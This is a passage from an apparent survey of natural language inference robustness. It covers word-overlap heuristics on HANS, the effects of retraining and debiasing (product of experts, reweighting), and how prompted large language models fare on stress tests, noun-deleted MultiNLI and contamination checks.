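Someone looking at a single run could have concluded that BERT handles swaps fairly well or that it cannot handle them at all. The failure on passives is much more consistent across runs. The broader conclusion also holds, because even the best of the 100 models scored only slightly above 50% on the overlap non-entailments and far below 50% on the other two groups.

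McCoy and colleagues think training can end in many different solutions that fit MultiNLI about equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models that supports this. The models that did well on the overlap non-entailments and those that failed form two separate groups. A model can be changed gradually into another in its own group without a large rise in training error along the way, but not into one in the other group.

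Zhou and colleagues found the same instability in other pretrained models. Over ten runs, the standard deviation was 1.0 to 1.8 points on HANS, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 on MultiNLI. As on Breaking NLI, most of BERT's variation (here over 99%, calculated from their figures) came from examples whose results changed together. HANS is therefore closer to a test of 30 constructions than of 30,000 separate inferences. ESIM scored 49.9% with a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, probably because it predicts "entailment" almost every time whatever the random seed.

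Results from different research teams vary even more. These are overall HANS scores for the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa:

| Study | Runs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, original test (calculated) | 1 | 55% | |
| McCoy and colleagues, repeated training (calculated) | 100 | 57% | |
| Zhou and colleagues (also trained on SNLI) | 10 | 62.3% | 72.5% |
| *Looking at the Overlooked* | 3 | 63.9% | 73.3% |
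| Min and colleagues | 10 | 52% | |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 3 | 52.4% | 74.5% |

The most recent row comes from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026). BERT's average ranges over 12 points, far more than the variation between random seeds in Zhou and colleagues' runs. Differences in training code and settings probably caused this. An improvement of a few points on HANS therefore means little unless the same team trained both models, preferably several times. RoBERTa's lead over BERT is more trustworthy, because all three teams that tested both models found it.

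Larger models' HANS scores can also vary between runs. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples from SNLI or MultiNLI. Average HANS scores ranged from 51% to 67%, with a spread of up to 7.8 points over three runs. They also compared progress on HANS during training with progress on six other test sets, controlling for accuracy on the training task. Depending on the model, the scores sometimes moved together and sometimes moved in opposite directions. A high HANS score is therefore poor evidence that a model will do well on other unfamiliar data.

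### Errors at full and low overlap

HANS covers only one end of the range, where overlap is complete. *Looking at the Overlooked* examines the rest with ordinary SNLI pairs, using BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MultiNLI:

| Overlap | BERT, entailments | BERT, non-entailments | RoBERTa, entailments | RoBERTa, non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.7% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 95.9% | 92.7% |
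| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 91.5% | 84.5% |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 77.2% | 93.6% |

In the first row, the models make the same error on sentences that people wrote, so the failure on HANS is not just a product of its templates. But the error nearly disappears when the hypothesis contains even a few new words. In Breaking NLI, a replaced word makes the two sentences visibly different, which may be why BERT does much better there than on HANS.

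Overlap still has some influence on predictions for ordinary pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite MultiNLI pairs to remove surface patterns, including three forms of word overlap, while preserving the correct label. Removing the overlap patterns made BERT and RoBERTa less likely to predict entailment. Rewriting also changes other things about a sentence, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

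At low overlap, the models err in the opposite direction. When a hypothesis shares less than a fifth of its words with the premise, BERT correctly labels almost every non-entailment but recognizes only 55.5% of the entailments. *Looking at the Overlooked* calls this the reverse word-overlap bias and finds that it affects a wider range of pairs than the bias towards entailment at high overlap. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) also lists low overlap among the features that make language models more likely to answer "neutral."

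"Bias" may be too strong a word here. "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside," but a model needs the knowledge that a couple are people and that grass is usually outdoors to recognize this. A model without that knowledge would answer "neutral" even if it ignored overlap. BERT also does slightly better on entailments with no shared words than on those with a few, which a simple rule based on overlap would not predict. Comparing pairs that need the same knowledge but differ in overlap would help separate the effect of overlap from that of missing knowledge.

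## Retraining and debiasing as remedies

A model may fail a challenge set because its design keeps it from learning what the test requires, or because it could fit its training data without learning it. Retraining can help distinguish these causes. Researchers add examples like those in the challenge set to the training data, retrain the model, and test it again. If the model then does well, its design did not cause the original failure.

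Liu, Schwartz and Smith developed this idea in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, the 2019 paper that also found the three rules for the number stress test. They train a model on an ordinary dataset, fine-tune it on a small number of challenge examples, and compare its scores on both test sets before and after:

| Challenge score | Ordinary score | Likely cause of the original failure |
|---|---|---|
| rises | holds steady | the training data lacked such examples |
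| stays low | holds steady | the model cannot easily learn from such examples |
| rises | falls | the challenge set differs from the ordinary data in some other way, such as its mix of labels |

Breaking NLI consists mostly of contradictions, so a model fine-tuned on some of its pairs might just learn to answer "contradiction" more often everywhere, which could easily produce the last result.

Even when retraining clearly improves a model's accuracy on a challenge set, the model may have learned only to recognize the set's wording. Testing it on different wording helps show whether this is the case, and two early studies did so.

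### Training on one added phrase

Naik and colleagues copied every MultiNLI training pair, added "and false is not true" to the copy, and retrained two sentence encoders on the originals and copies together. They then tested both encoders on MultiNLI, on the negation stress test, which uses the same phrase, and on a version with a new phrase, "green is not red." These are the results on the matched data:

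| Model | Training data | MultiNLI | "False is not true" | "Green is not red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bidirectional LSTM | MultiNLI | 70.2% | 51.4% | |
| | with added phrase | 70.2% | 68.9% | 49.0% |
| Stacked encoder | MultiNLI | 74.2% | 39.5% | |
| | with added phrase | 66.6% | 49.3% | 49.9% |

The LSTM recovered almost completely on the phrase it had trained on, and its performance on MultiNLI did not drop. It did about as badly on the new phrase as it had on the old one before retraining. It had learned to ignore a particular string of words rather than irrelevant additions in general. Naik and colleagues object that people ignore such phrases without practice, and that a model should not have to train on the specific distraction. They give no score on the new phrase before retraining, so the training may have helped a little.

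With the added data, the stacked encoder lost almost eight points on MultiNLI. Naik and colleagues say it declined on every test, but its negation score rose by ten points, although it still got half the negation pairs wrong. The two models therefore reacted very differently to the same added data, which suggests that the training data was not the only cause of the failures.

### Training on HANS-like examples

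McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, an increase of about 8%, and retrained all four of their models. None of the added examples appears in HANS itself. The HANS columns show accuracy on non-entailments before and after:

| Model | MultiNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72.4% → 66.0% | 1% → 26% | 2% → 74% | 3% → 100% |
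| ESIM | 77.3% → 77.6% | 1% → 100% | 2% → 100% | 1% → 100% |
| SPINN | 67.0% → 63.9% | 2% → 90% | 6% → 100% | 11% → 100% |
| BERT | 84.1% → 84.4% | 16% → 100% | 4% → 100% | 16% → 100% |

The training data was clearly the main problem for ESIM and BERT, since both models learned the new examples perfectly and lost no accuracy on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention is limited by its design, which ignores word order. It can learn that "if" or "probably" means a conclusion may not follow, but it still fails on most of the overlap examples, and the added data lowered its MultiNLI accuracy by six points.

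To check whether the models had just memorized the 30 templates, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six templates out of the added data and testing the models on those six. BERT averaged 56% on unseen non-entailment templates, up from 12% with MultiNLI alone, but its average on unseen entailment templates fell from about 98% to 73% (all four figures are calculated). Part of the improvement therefore came from predicting "entailment" less often.

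Retraining sometimes transferred well to kinds of sentences missing from the added data. Without any added examples of sentences beginning with an adverb, BERT accepted 96% of the valid conclusions from premises with words like "certainly" and rejected 84% of the invalid ones from premises with words like "probably." It did much worse on passives. When the added data contained only invalid conclusions from passive sentences, BERT rejected all the valid ones, and when it contained only valid conclusions, BERT accepted all the invalid ones. It seems to have learned to give all passives the same label instead of identifying who did what.

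McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison sentences, which use a different vocabulary and a construction absent from HANS. Retraining raised its accuracy on non-entailments from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. BERT still labelled all the entailments correctly, so on these sentences it had not simply become more reluctant to answer "entailment."

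### A preference for overlap without a shortcut in the data

The retraining results suggest that models would not learn to rely on word overlap if they were trained on a dataset where overlap does not predict the label. Moosavi, de Boer and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness by Augmenting Training Sentences with Predicate-Argument Structures*, tested this with SWAG, a dataset where a model reads a description of a situation and picks the most plausible of four continuations. A classifier using only overlap features scored 26% on SWAG, about the same as guessing, compared with 65% on MultiNLI.

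They then replaced one wrong continuation in each test item with a near copy of the description. One version swapped subject and object, turning "Someone holds up a key" into "a key holds up someone." Another replaced the first verb with its WordNet antonym, so people "sitting" on terraces became people "standing" on them. BERT's accuracy fell from 81.1% on the ordinary items to 27.7% with the swaps and to 18.3%, below chance, with the antonyms.

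Overlap did not predict the right answer in training, yet BERT usually preferred the continuation that repeated the description. SWAG may contain too few wrong answers that repeat the description to discourage this preference. The preference may also come from pretraining, where BERT learned to judge whether one sentence followed another, because neighboring sentences often share words. RoBERTa, whose pretraining leaves out that task, did better but still scored only 49.1% and 31.7%. Removing a shortcut from the training data may therefore not be enough, and the data may also need examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

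### Product of experts

Writing such examples is laborious, and the results on passives show that a model can generalize incorrectly from them. Debiasing methods try to make better use of the existing data by changing how much the model learns from each pair. One of the most common is product of experts.

It begins with a weak model that can use only the shortcut. For word overlap, its inputs might be the share of hypothesis words found in the premise and whether the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. Once trained, this model stays fixed. For each training pair it gives a probability $b_k$ to each label $k$, and the main model gives a probability $p_k$. Training multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1:

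$$\hat p_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

The main model then learns from the errors of the combined prediction $\hat p$. At test time it works alone.

Suppose the hypothesis consists entirely of premise words, so the weak model gives entailment 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. The main model is still unsure, with 0.4 for entailment and 0.3 for each of the others (all invented numbers). The combined probability of entailment is

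$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.32}{0.38} \approx 0.84$$

and each of the other labels gets about 0.08. With the usual training objective, the push towards the correct label is proportional to 1 minus its probability:

| Correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| entailment (shortcut right) | 0.60 | 0.16 |
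| neutral (shortcut wrong) | 0.70 | 0.92 |

In ordinary training, the two pairs count about equally. With product of experts, the pair that contradicts the shortcut counts almost six times as much as the other, so learning the shortcut that the weak model already uses does little to reduce the training loss. Reweighting is a simpler alternative that multiplies each pair's training loss by 1 minus the weak model's probability for the correct label. Here the weights are 0.2 for the pair that fits the shortcut and 0.9 for the pair that contradicts it.

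Both methods depend on pairs that contradict the shortcut, which are rare in MultiNLI. They also require someone to name the shortcut in advance.

### Effects on other tests

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, a different team from the inoculation study's, checked whether removing one shortcut helps with others. They trained BERT on MultiNLI with weak models for three shortcuts: word overlap, the hypothesis alone, and sentence length. Their lexical test combines Breaking NLI with the antonym stress test. Except in the last column, the debiased models use product of experts:

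| Test | Plain BERT | Overlap | Hypothesis only | Length | All three in one product | Three reweighted models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 63.8% | 71.0% | 63.8% | 59.5% | 61.5% | 72.5% |
| Lexical test | 85.6% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 88.4% | 87.7% |
| Length-mismatch stress test | 82.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Hard SNLI pairs | 72.2% | 71.4% | 71.8% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 72.6% |
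| MultiNLI | 83.5% | 82.8% | 83.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 84.5% |

Debiasing against overlap raised the HANS score by seven points and the lexical score by two. It slightly lowered the scores on MultiNLI and all five other challenge sets, and the table omits all or part of the results for three of those sets. Putting all three weak models into one product lowered the HANS score below plain BERT's. Training three separate models and combining their predictions worked best, but Liu and colleagues do not compare this with combining three ordinary BERT models, which might also have raised some scores.

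About 90% of the pairs in the lexical test are contradictions (calculated), so a model can score higher just by predicting entailment less often, as it can on Breaking NLI alone. BERT's gain on the test therefore does not show that it learned more about words.

Moosavi and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds and found that debiasing against overlap raised scores on all three parts of HANS by 6 to 16 points. But it barely changed BERT's scores on two stress tests, which went from 59.5% to 59.1% on word overlap and from 55.5% to 55.6% on negation. This makes sense because most errors on these two tests are false neutrals, and a method that discourages "entailment" predictions at high overlap does not correct them.

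### More varied training data

Liu and colleagues also doubled the size of MultiNLI by adding automatically edited copies of its examples. Replacing words in the hypothesis with WordNet synonyms and keeping the label lowered the lexical score slightly, from 85.6% to 85.2%. Synonym replacement teaches the model which changes preserve the label, but Breaking NLI mostly requires recognizing changes that alter it. Some of the new labels were also wrong, since annotators agreed with only 82% of a small sample. Swapping premise and hypothesis worked better, raising the lexical score to 86.3% and the average on four of the stress tests from 63.5% to 66.5%.

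Adding real data from other sources helped more. When Liu and colleagues trained the base version of RoBERTa on four NLI datasets instead of MultiNLI alone, its lexical score rose from 89.6% to 94.7% and its HANS score from 72.0% to 77.0%. The large version's lexical score rose from 92.4% to 94.9%, but its HANS score stayed at about 80%. One of the four datasets was Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool existing models.

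A better pretrained model can improve results as much as debiasing. The base RoBERTa with ordinary training on MultiNLI beat the overlap-debiased BERT on both HANS and the lexical test.

### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava remove the need to name shortcuts by hand. In UNMASK, GPT-4o reads unlabelled training pairs and writes possible surface patterns as short programs, which a computer can then run on the whole dataset. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label. On MultiNLI, most of the final ten involve word overlap or negation. A weak model that uses these patterns then serves in product-of-experts training. The results on HANS non-entailments are averages over three runs:

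| HANS non-entailments | BERT, ordinary → debiased | RoBERTa, ordinary → debiased |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 9.5% → 54.3% | 80.5% → 88.4% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% → 15.3% | 30.2% → 36.4% |
| Constituent | 5.3% → 29.0% | 40.7% → 52.0% |

Debiasing lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by less than a percentage point. The three debiased runs scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4% on the overlap examples, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. It is clearer that debiasing helped, since even the worst run scored far above the average for BERT with ordinary training. Rewriting sentence pairs to remove the patterns affected BERT's predictions roughly half as much after debiasing, again with large differences between runs, so BERT still relied on the patterns to some extent.

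Removing a shortcut more forcefully can lower accuracy on other examples. Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE, which deletes the directions in a model's internal vectors that correspond to the shortcut patterns. BERT's accuracy on subsequence non-entailments rose to 35.8%, but it lost about 15 points on MultiNLI and correctly labelled only 72% of the HANS entailments.

### Adding the meaning of each sentence

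Another approach is to give the model information that the shortcut does not use. Moosavi and colleagues added the subject and object of each verb to the training sentences, but not to the test sentences. BERT improved slightly on HANS and all three of the stress tests they used, while RoBERTa did not benefit.

The meaning graphs of Min and colleagues had opposite effects on BERT depending on whether it also received the sentences. Trained on the sentences alone, BERT labelled 94.7% of the HANS pairs "entailment," and with the graphs alone it did so even more often. Min and colleagues suggest that the model trained on graphs alone matched the names in the two graphs and ignored how the graphs connected them. With both the sentences and the graphs, BERT became biased the other way and labelled about 87% of the pairs "non-entailment." It even gave that label to "Clearly the bankers waited"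 and "The bankers waited," whose graphs differ only by the part for "clearly."

The length of training may matter more than the graphs. Min and colleagues fine-tuned their models for three passes through the data, but they note that training for more than ten significantly improved HANS scores with or without graphs.

Adding the graphs to GPT-4o's prompts raised its HANS score by five points, to 87%, but lowered its MultiNLI score from 91% to 75%. The graphs made the model answer "no" more often on both datasets. That helped on HANS, where it had accepted too many false conclusions, and hurt on MultiNLI, where most of the extra rejections were wrong.

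## Large language models on the same kinds of test

A large language model can label sentence pairs without being fine-tuned on SNLI or MultiNLI. A researcher writes a prompt with an instruction, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model answers with a label. A few-shot prompt also includes a handful of labelled pairs, which do not change the model's parameters, while a zero-shot prompt includes none.

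A model used this way may or may not have learned that "nobody" signals contradiction or that shared words signal entailment. Outsiders usually can't tell, because developers rarely disclose all their training data. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) could not determine from OpenAI's documentation which tasks the company had used for fine-tuning. SNLI, MultiNLI and HANS have also been online with their labels for years, so a model may have read the test pairs during pretraining, a problem researchers call contamination.

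The prompt also has to replace the instructions that the crowdworkers received. A typical prompt asks whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, but doesn't mention that both sentences describe the same event, so a model that answers "neutral" to the saxophone pair has followed its instructions. Labelled examples can convey the convention indirectly, but results vary widely with the prompt's wording. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, got 71% on a sample of SNLI with a prompt written for OpenAI's models. Meta's LLaMA 2 got 39% with the same prompt and 61% with a different one.

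### Single-word substitutions

No prompted language model appears to have a published score on Breaking NLI. The closest result is in *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025), which tested seven open models on several datasets, including Figurative-NLI. Each premise in Figurative-NLI contains a metaphorical verb. The hypothesis replaces that verb either with a literal verb that means the same, which gives an entailment, or with the literal verb's antonym, which does not.

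With a few examples and an instruction to reason step by step, the seven models scored between 86% and 95%, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring highest. A fine-tuned RoBERTa had scored 88%. The seven models must have used the meaning of the verbs, because a model that accepted every hypothesis resembling its premise would have failed on the antonyms. The dataset has only two labels, so models don't have to choose between neutral and contradiction. It also contains no countries, planets or other co-hyponyms, which make up most of Breaking NLI.

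Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri nevertheless conclude that overlap affects the models more than metaphor does. When another language model rewrote the metaphors as literal paraphrases, the two sentences in each pair became less alike and Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy on Figurative-NLI fell from 95.4% to 88.6%. But some of the paraphrases changed the correct label. In one pair from another dataset, a fashion house's "muse" became a "model," so the sentence no longer entailed that she was its muse. Similarity also predicts accuracy poorly across datasets. Qwen2.5-72B did better on the dataset with the least similar sentences (90.5%) than on one with much more similar sentences (85.2%).

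*MERGE* (Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze, 2025) also replaces single words, but makes the same replacement in both sentences. If "girl" occurs in both the premise and the hypothesis, the same new noun replaces it in each, and the label should not change. Language models such as BERT generate the replacements, and a filter keeps only words to which the generating model assigns a higher probability in that position than the original. In a final check of 100 variants from each dataset, 91% of the SNLI variants and at least 98% of the MultiNLI variants were fluent and had the right label.

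Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, prompted with six examples, labelled the individual variants about as accurately as the originals, but their scores fell when they had to get a high proportion of a pair's variants right. Zgreabăn and colleagues conclude that both these models and the fine-tuned ones generalize poorly. Part of that drop comes from the stricter scoring rule itself. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would get all of 20 variants right only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time. The test measures consistency and is a poor measure of whether models understand word relations, because the label never depends on how the new word relates to the old one.

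### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

Ye and colleagues tested earlier OpenAI models on pairs edited with TextFlint, a toolkit for robustness tests. The three edits are called SwapAnt, NumWord and AddSent; as the names indicate, they swap in an antonym, change a number word and add a sentence. The antonym results, averaged over three prompts, depend heavily on whether the prompt contained examples:

| Model | Dataset | No examples, original → edited | Three examples, original → edited |
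|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | SNLI | 88.8% → 42.8% | 94.7% → 93.3% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | MultiNLI, matched | 80.1% → 44.1% | 94.6% → 83.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | SNLI | 81.4% → 61.4% | 94.7% → 45.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | MultiNLI, matched | 70.1% → 79.0% | 98.7% → 82.4% |

Three examples cannot teach a model hundreds of antonyms, so the jump from 42.8% to 93.3% suggests that gpt-3.5-turbo already knew most of the words and learned from the examples which label to use. But text-davinci-003 got worse on the edited SNLI pairs when given examples, so this explanation does not hold generally.

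A bias toward one label could also produce large swings in accuracy. With one example, the older text-davinci-001 labelled 98% of the original MultiNLI pairs correctly and 4% of the edited ones, although its accuracy on the larger MultiNLI samples was only about 40%. A model that almost always gives one label would score this way if nearly all the original pairs have that label and nearly all the edited pairs have another. As on Breaking NLI, a high score on such pairs may reflect this bias as much as knowledge of words.

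The other edits also lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy. With no examples in the prompt, changing numbers in the matched MultiNLI pairs lowered it from 70.1% to 22.4%, and adding a sentence lowered it from 69.0% to 58.8%. With three examples in the prompt, accuracy on the pairs with an added sentence was even lower, at 42.7%.

Basmov and colleagues wrote or collected pairs that people find trivial, and prompted the models without examples. The table gives accuracy for the later of the two GPT-4 versions they tested:

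| Inference | Correct label | People | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Princess Mary has given birth" → "Someone has given birth" | entailment | 100% | 53% | 100% |
| "blue and purple pansies" → "pansies" | entailment | 89% | 43% | 70% |
| "a dress" → "a long dress" | neutral | 94% | 42% | 56% |
| "allegedly inhabiting the home" → "inhabiting the home" | neutral | 100% | 9% | 38% |

The second and third rows require a model to tell which of two descriptions is more specific, which Breaking NLI hardly tests. GPT-4 was far from reliable at this. Its earlier version scored higher on the last two rows (88% and 70%) but lower on the first (84%). The update seems to have made GPT-4 more likely to answer "entailment," which raised or lowered its accuracy depending on the correct label.

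The last row resembles HANS, because the hypothesis is the premise with one adverb removed. GPT-4 accepted 61% of these hypotheses. Basmov and colleagues doubt that word overlap was the reason. When they put premises inside phrases such as "I suspect that," which should make the label neutral, ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often than before. The original premise was still there in full, so overlap stayed the same and cannot explain the increase, though it may have contributed to the high starting level. They also report that overlap did not make ChatGPT noticeably more likely to answer "entailment" on a subset of HANS.

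### Explanations for every label

*Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) reports the newest published scores for prompted models on both HANS and the NLI stress tests. It compares three kinds of prompt, each with eight labelled SNLI pairs. The first gives only the labels. The second adds an explanation of why each label is correct, and the model writes its own explanation before answering.

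In the third kind, which is their proposal, every example comes with an explanation for each of the three possible labels, followed by the correct one. Given "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge," a model would have to make a case for entailment, for neutral and for contradiction before it chose. If $x$ is the sentence pair and $r_e$, $r_n$ and $r_c$ are the three explanations, the model picks the label

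$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\ p(y \mid r_e, r_n, r_c, x)$$

The second kind of prompt uses only one explanation, so a model that starts by justifying the wrong label has nothing to weigh it against. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the examples for all five models. The scores are averages over four random choices of examples and test pairs, with up to 500 pairs per test:

| Model | HANS: labels only | HANS: one explanation | HANS: all labels explained | Stress tests: labels only | Stress tests: one explanation | Stress tests: all labels explained |
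|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.1% | 86.4% | 88.9% | 78.3% | 81.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.9% | 87.8% | 88.4% | 84.3% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.1% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 80.5% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 81.0% | 84.1% | 84.5% | 74.3% | 78.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 74.7% | 78.5% | 81.7% | 66.0% | 67.4% | 68.1% |

Explaining every label gave the best score in all ten comparisons. On HANS, the gain over examples without explanations was 12 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash but less than one point for GPT-4o, well within the variation from choosing different examples.

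The plain scores are more informative about word overlap than the gains. Half of HANS consists of entailments, so a model that scores 88% overall must have rejected at least about 76% of the false conclusions. The fine-tuned BERT models mostly rejected well under a third. Even without explanations, therefore, GPT-4o did not follow the overlap heuristic the way those models did. Contamination is still possible, since HANS and the stress tests had been public for years.

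The stress-test column combines results for several edits, including the added phrases and the changes in length, with no separate score for antonyms, so it can't be used to judge what the models have learned about word relations.

Explanations can also lower accuracy. On ordinary SNLI pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 89.8% with plain examples to 82.7% with all labels explained, and Phi-4 fell from 85.5% to 80.5%. Honda and Oka suggest that the generated explanations do not quite match how SNLI's workers assigned labels. The same-event convention may contribute to this mismatch, because a model prompted to justify "neutral" can easily produce an explanation involving a second man with a different instrument. The longer prompts also cost nearly five times as much per pair with GPT-4o.

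Honda and Oka ran further experiments to find out where the improvement came from, using GPT-4o on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset written to fool existing models. Telling the model to think step by step worked about as well as giving it examples with one explanation each. Telling it to consider every label, without showing it how, did not help further, and the model often did not consider them all. Examples with all three explanations raised accuracy by about two to four points over examples with one.

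### Added words and unfamiliar text

Prompted models also seem less sensitive to meaningless additions. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, Aluguvelly (2026) added a slang filler such as "no cap" or "tbh" to the end of each hypothesis. This resembles the stress tests that add "and true is true," except that people do use these fillers when they write. On SNLI, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 87.9% to 86.3%, while two fine-tuned models lost more: RoBERTa-large fell from 93.1% to 89.8%, and the much smaller ELECTRA from 89.1% to 80.2%. GPT-3.5 lost about as much as RoBERTa, so prompting alone does not reduce the loss. GPT-4o-mini may have lost less simply because its training data contained more slang.

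ELECTRA's errors differ from those on the stress tests. It labelled 14% of the entailments that contained a filler as contradictions, whereas adding "and true is true" in the stress tests mostly produced false neutrals. The type of error evidently depends on which words are added, not only on the lower overlap.

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that language models do well on NLI pairs like those they trained on but decline quickly on others, which would suggest pattern recognition instead of deeper reasoning. The evidence he cites is old or weak. Two of his three NLI studies concern BERT. The third tested Llama 2 and Mistral on sentences from computer science papers, where the better model had an F1 score of 52, compared with 77 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa lost only about two points on a new subfield. The HANS results above, from models that had seen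 eight SNLI pairs in the prompt, are evidence against a general collapse in performance outside the training domain.

### MultiNLI without nouns

A model can also label a pair correctly when it should not be able to. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs and measured how much of their performance eight large language models kept. In the saxophone pair, this would leave "The is holding a" and "The is holding an electric." People find many such pairs difficult or impossible to label. A model that still succeeds may have memorized the item or may be using cues in the remaining words.

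Models start from different accuracies, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate the share of above-chance performance that survives:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the intact pairs, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy after the deletion, and $c$ is the accuracy of random guessing, 33.3% with three labels. OLMo 3 32B scored 90.8% on intact MultiNLI pairs and lost 17.5 points without nouns, which leaves 73.3%:

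$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{73.3 - 33.3}{90.8 - 33.3} = 100 \cdot \frac{40.0}{57.5} \approx 70$$

A value of 100 would mean no loss, and 0 a fall to guessing.

Models also tend to give a single answer when sentences are damaged. When the nouns were removed, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same label to 96% of the MultiNLI pairs. To correct for this, where a model's scores for each label were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each label's average score over all pairs from its score for a given pair, then picked the label with the highest result. This correction does not use the right answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49% of its performance with the correction and 22% without it.

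The table gives the results for the eight models and for RoBERTa, fine-tuned as a comparison. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds:

| System | MultiNLI, intact | MultiNLI, share kept | ANLI, intact | ANLI, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
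| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The systems that answer directly kept 36% to 72% of their performance on MultiNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which have the same kind of training data but very different sizes, kept almost the same share on MultiNLI. Shuffling the words gave a similar contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI. The four open models kept 32% to 52% of their MultiNLI performance after shuffling, so models can achieve a good part of a MultiNLI score without the sensitivity to word order that HANS tests.

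Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept nearly as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis treat it as the one exception and advise caution, because they ran it on only 400 items per task and had no label scores for correcting its answers. Chance could easily move its MultiNLI figure by six or seven points. The gap between the two tasks was 5 points for Grok and 13 for Mistral Large 3, which was also uncorrected, so the difference between reasoning and answering directly is less sharp than the ranges suggest. Other reasoning models would have to show the same pattern before one could attribute it to reasoning.

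### Checks for contamination

MultiNLI is older than ANLI and widely copied, so memorization could explain why models keep more of their performance on it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of memorization in three ways.

They first hid a word in each item and had Qwen3.8-27B restore it. The model often succeeded, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model restored 29% of the words in MultiNLI and between 27% and 34% in the three rounds of ANLI. They then measured the probabilities the models assigned to the least likely words in each item, which should be higher in memorized text. For OLMo 3 32B, these probabilities were higher in the first two rounds of ANLI than in MultiNLI.

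The third check was a direct search. OLMo's developers publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could look for exact runs of 13 words:

| Dataset | Premises found | Long hypotheses found |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 21% | 4% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 72% | 4% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 71% | 2% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 34% | 1% |

ANLI takes many of its premises from Wikipedia, which explains the high counts. If familiar text helped models handle missing nouns, they should have done better on ANLI, but they did much worse. The open models also did no better on individual items whose premises were in the data. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance.

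These checks cannot rule out memorization. The search covered the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the tested models, and would have missed reworded copies. The training data of GPT-4o and the other commercial models are not public.

### Cues and newly written items

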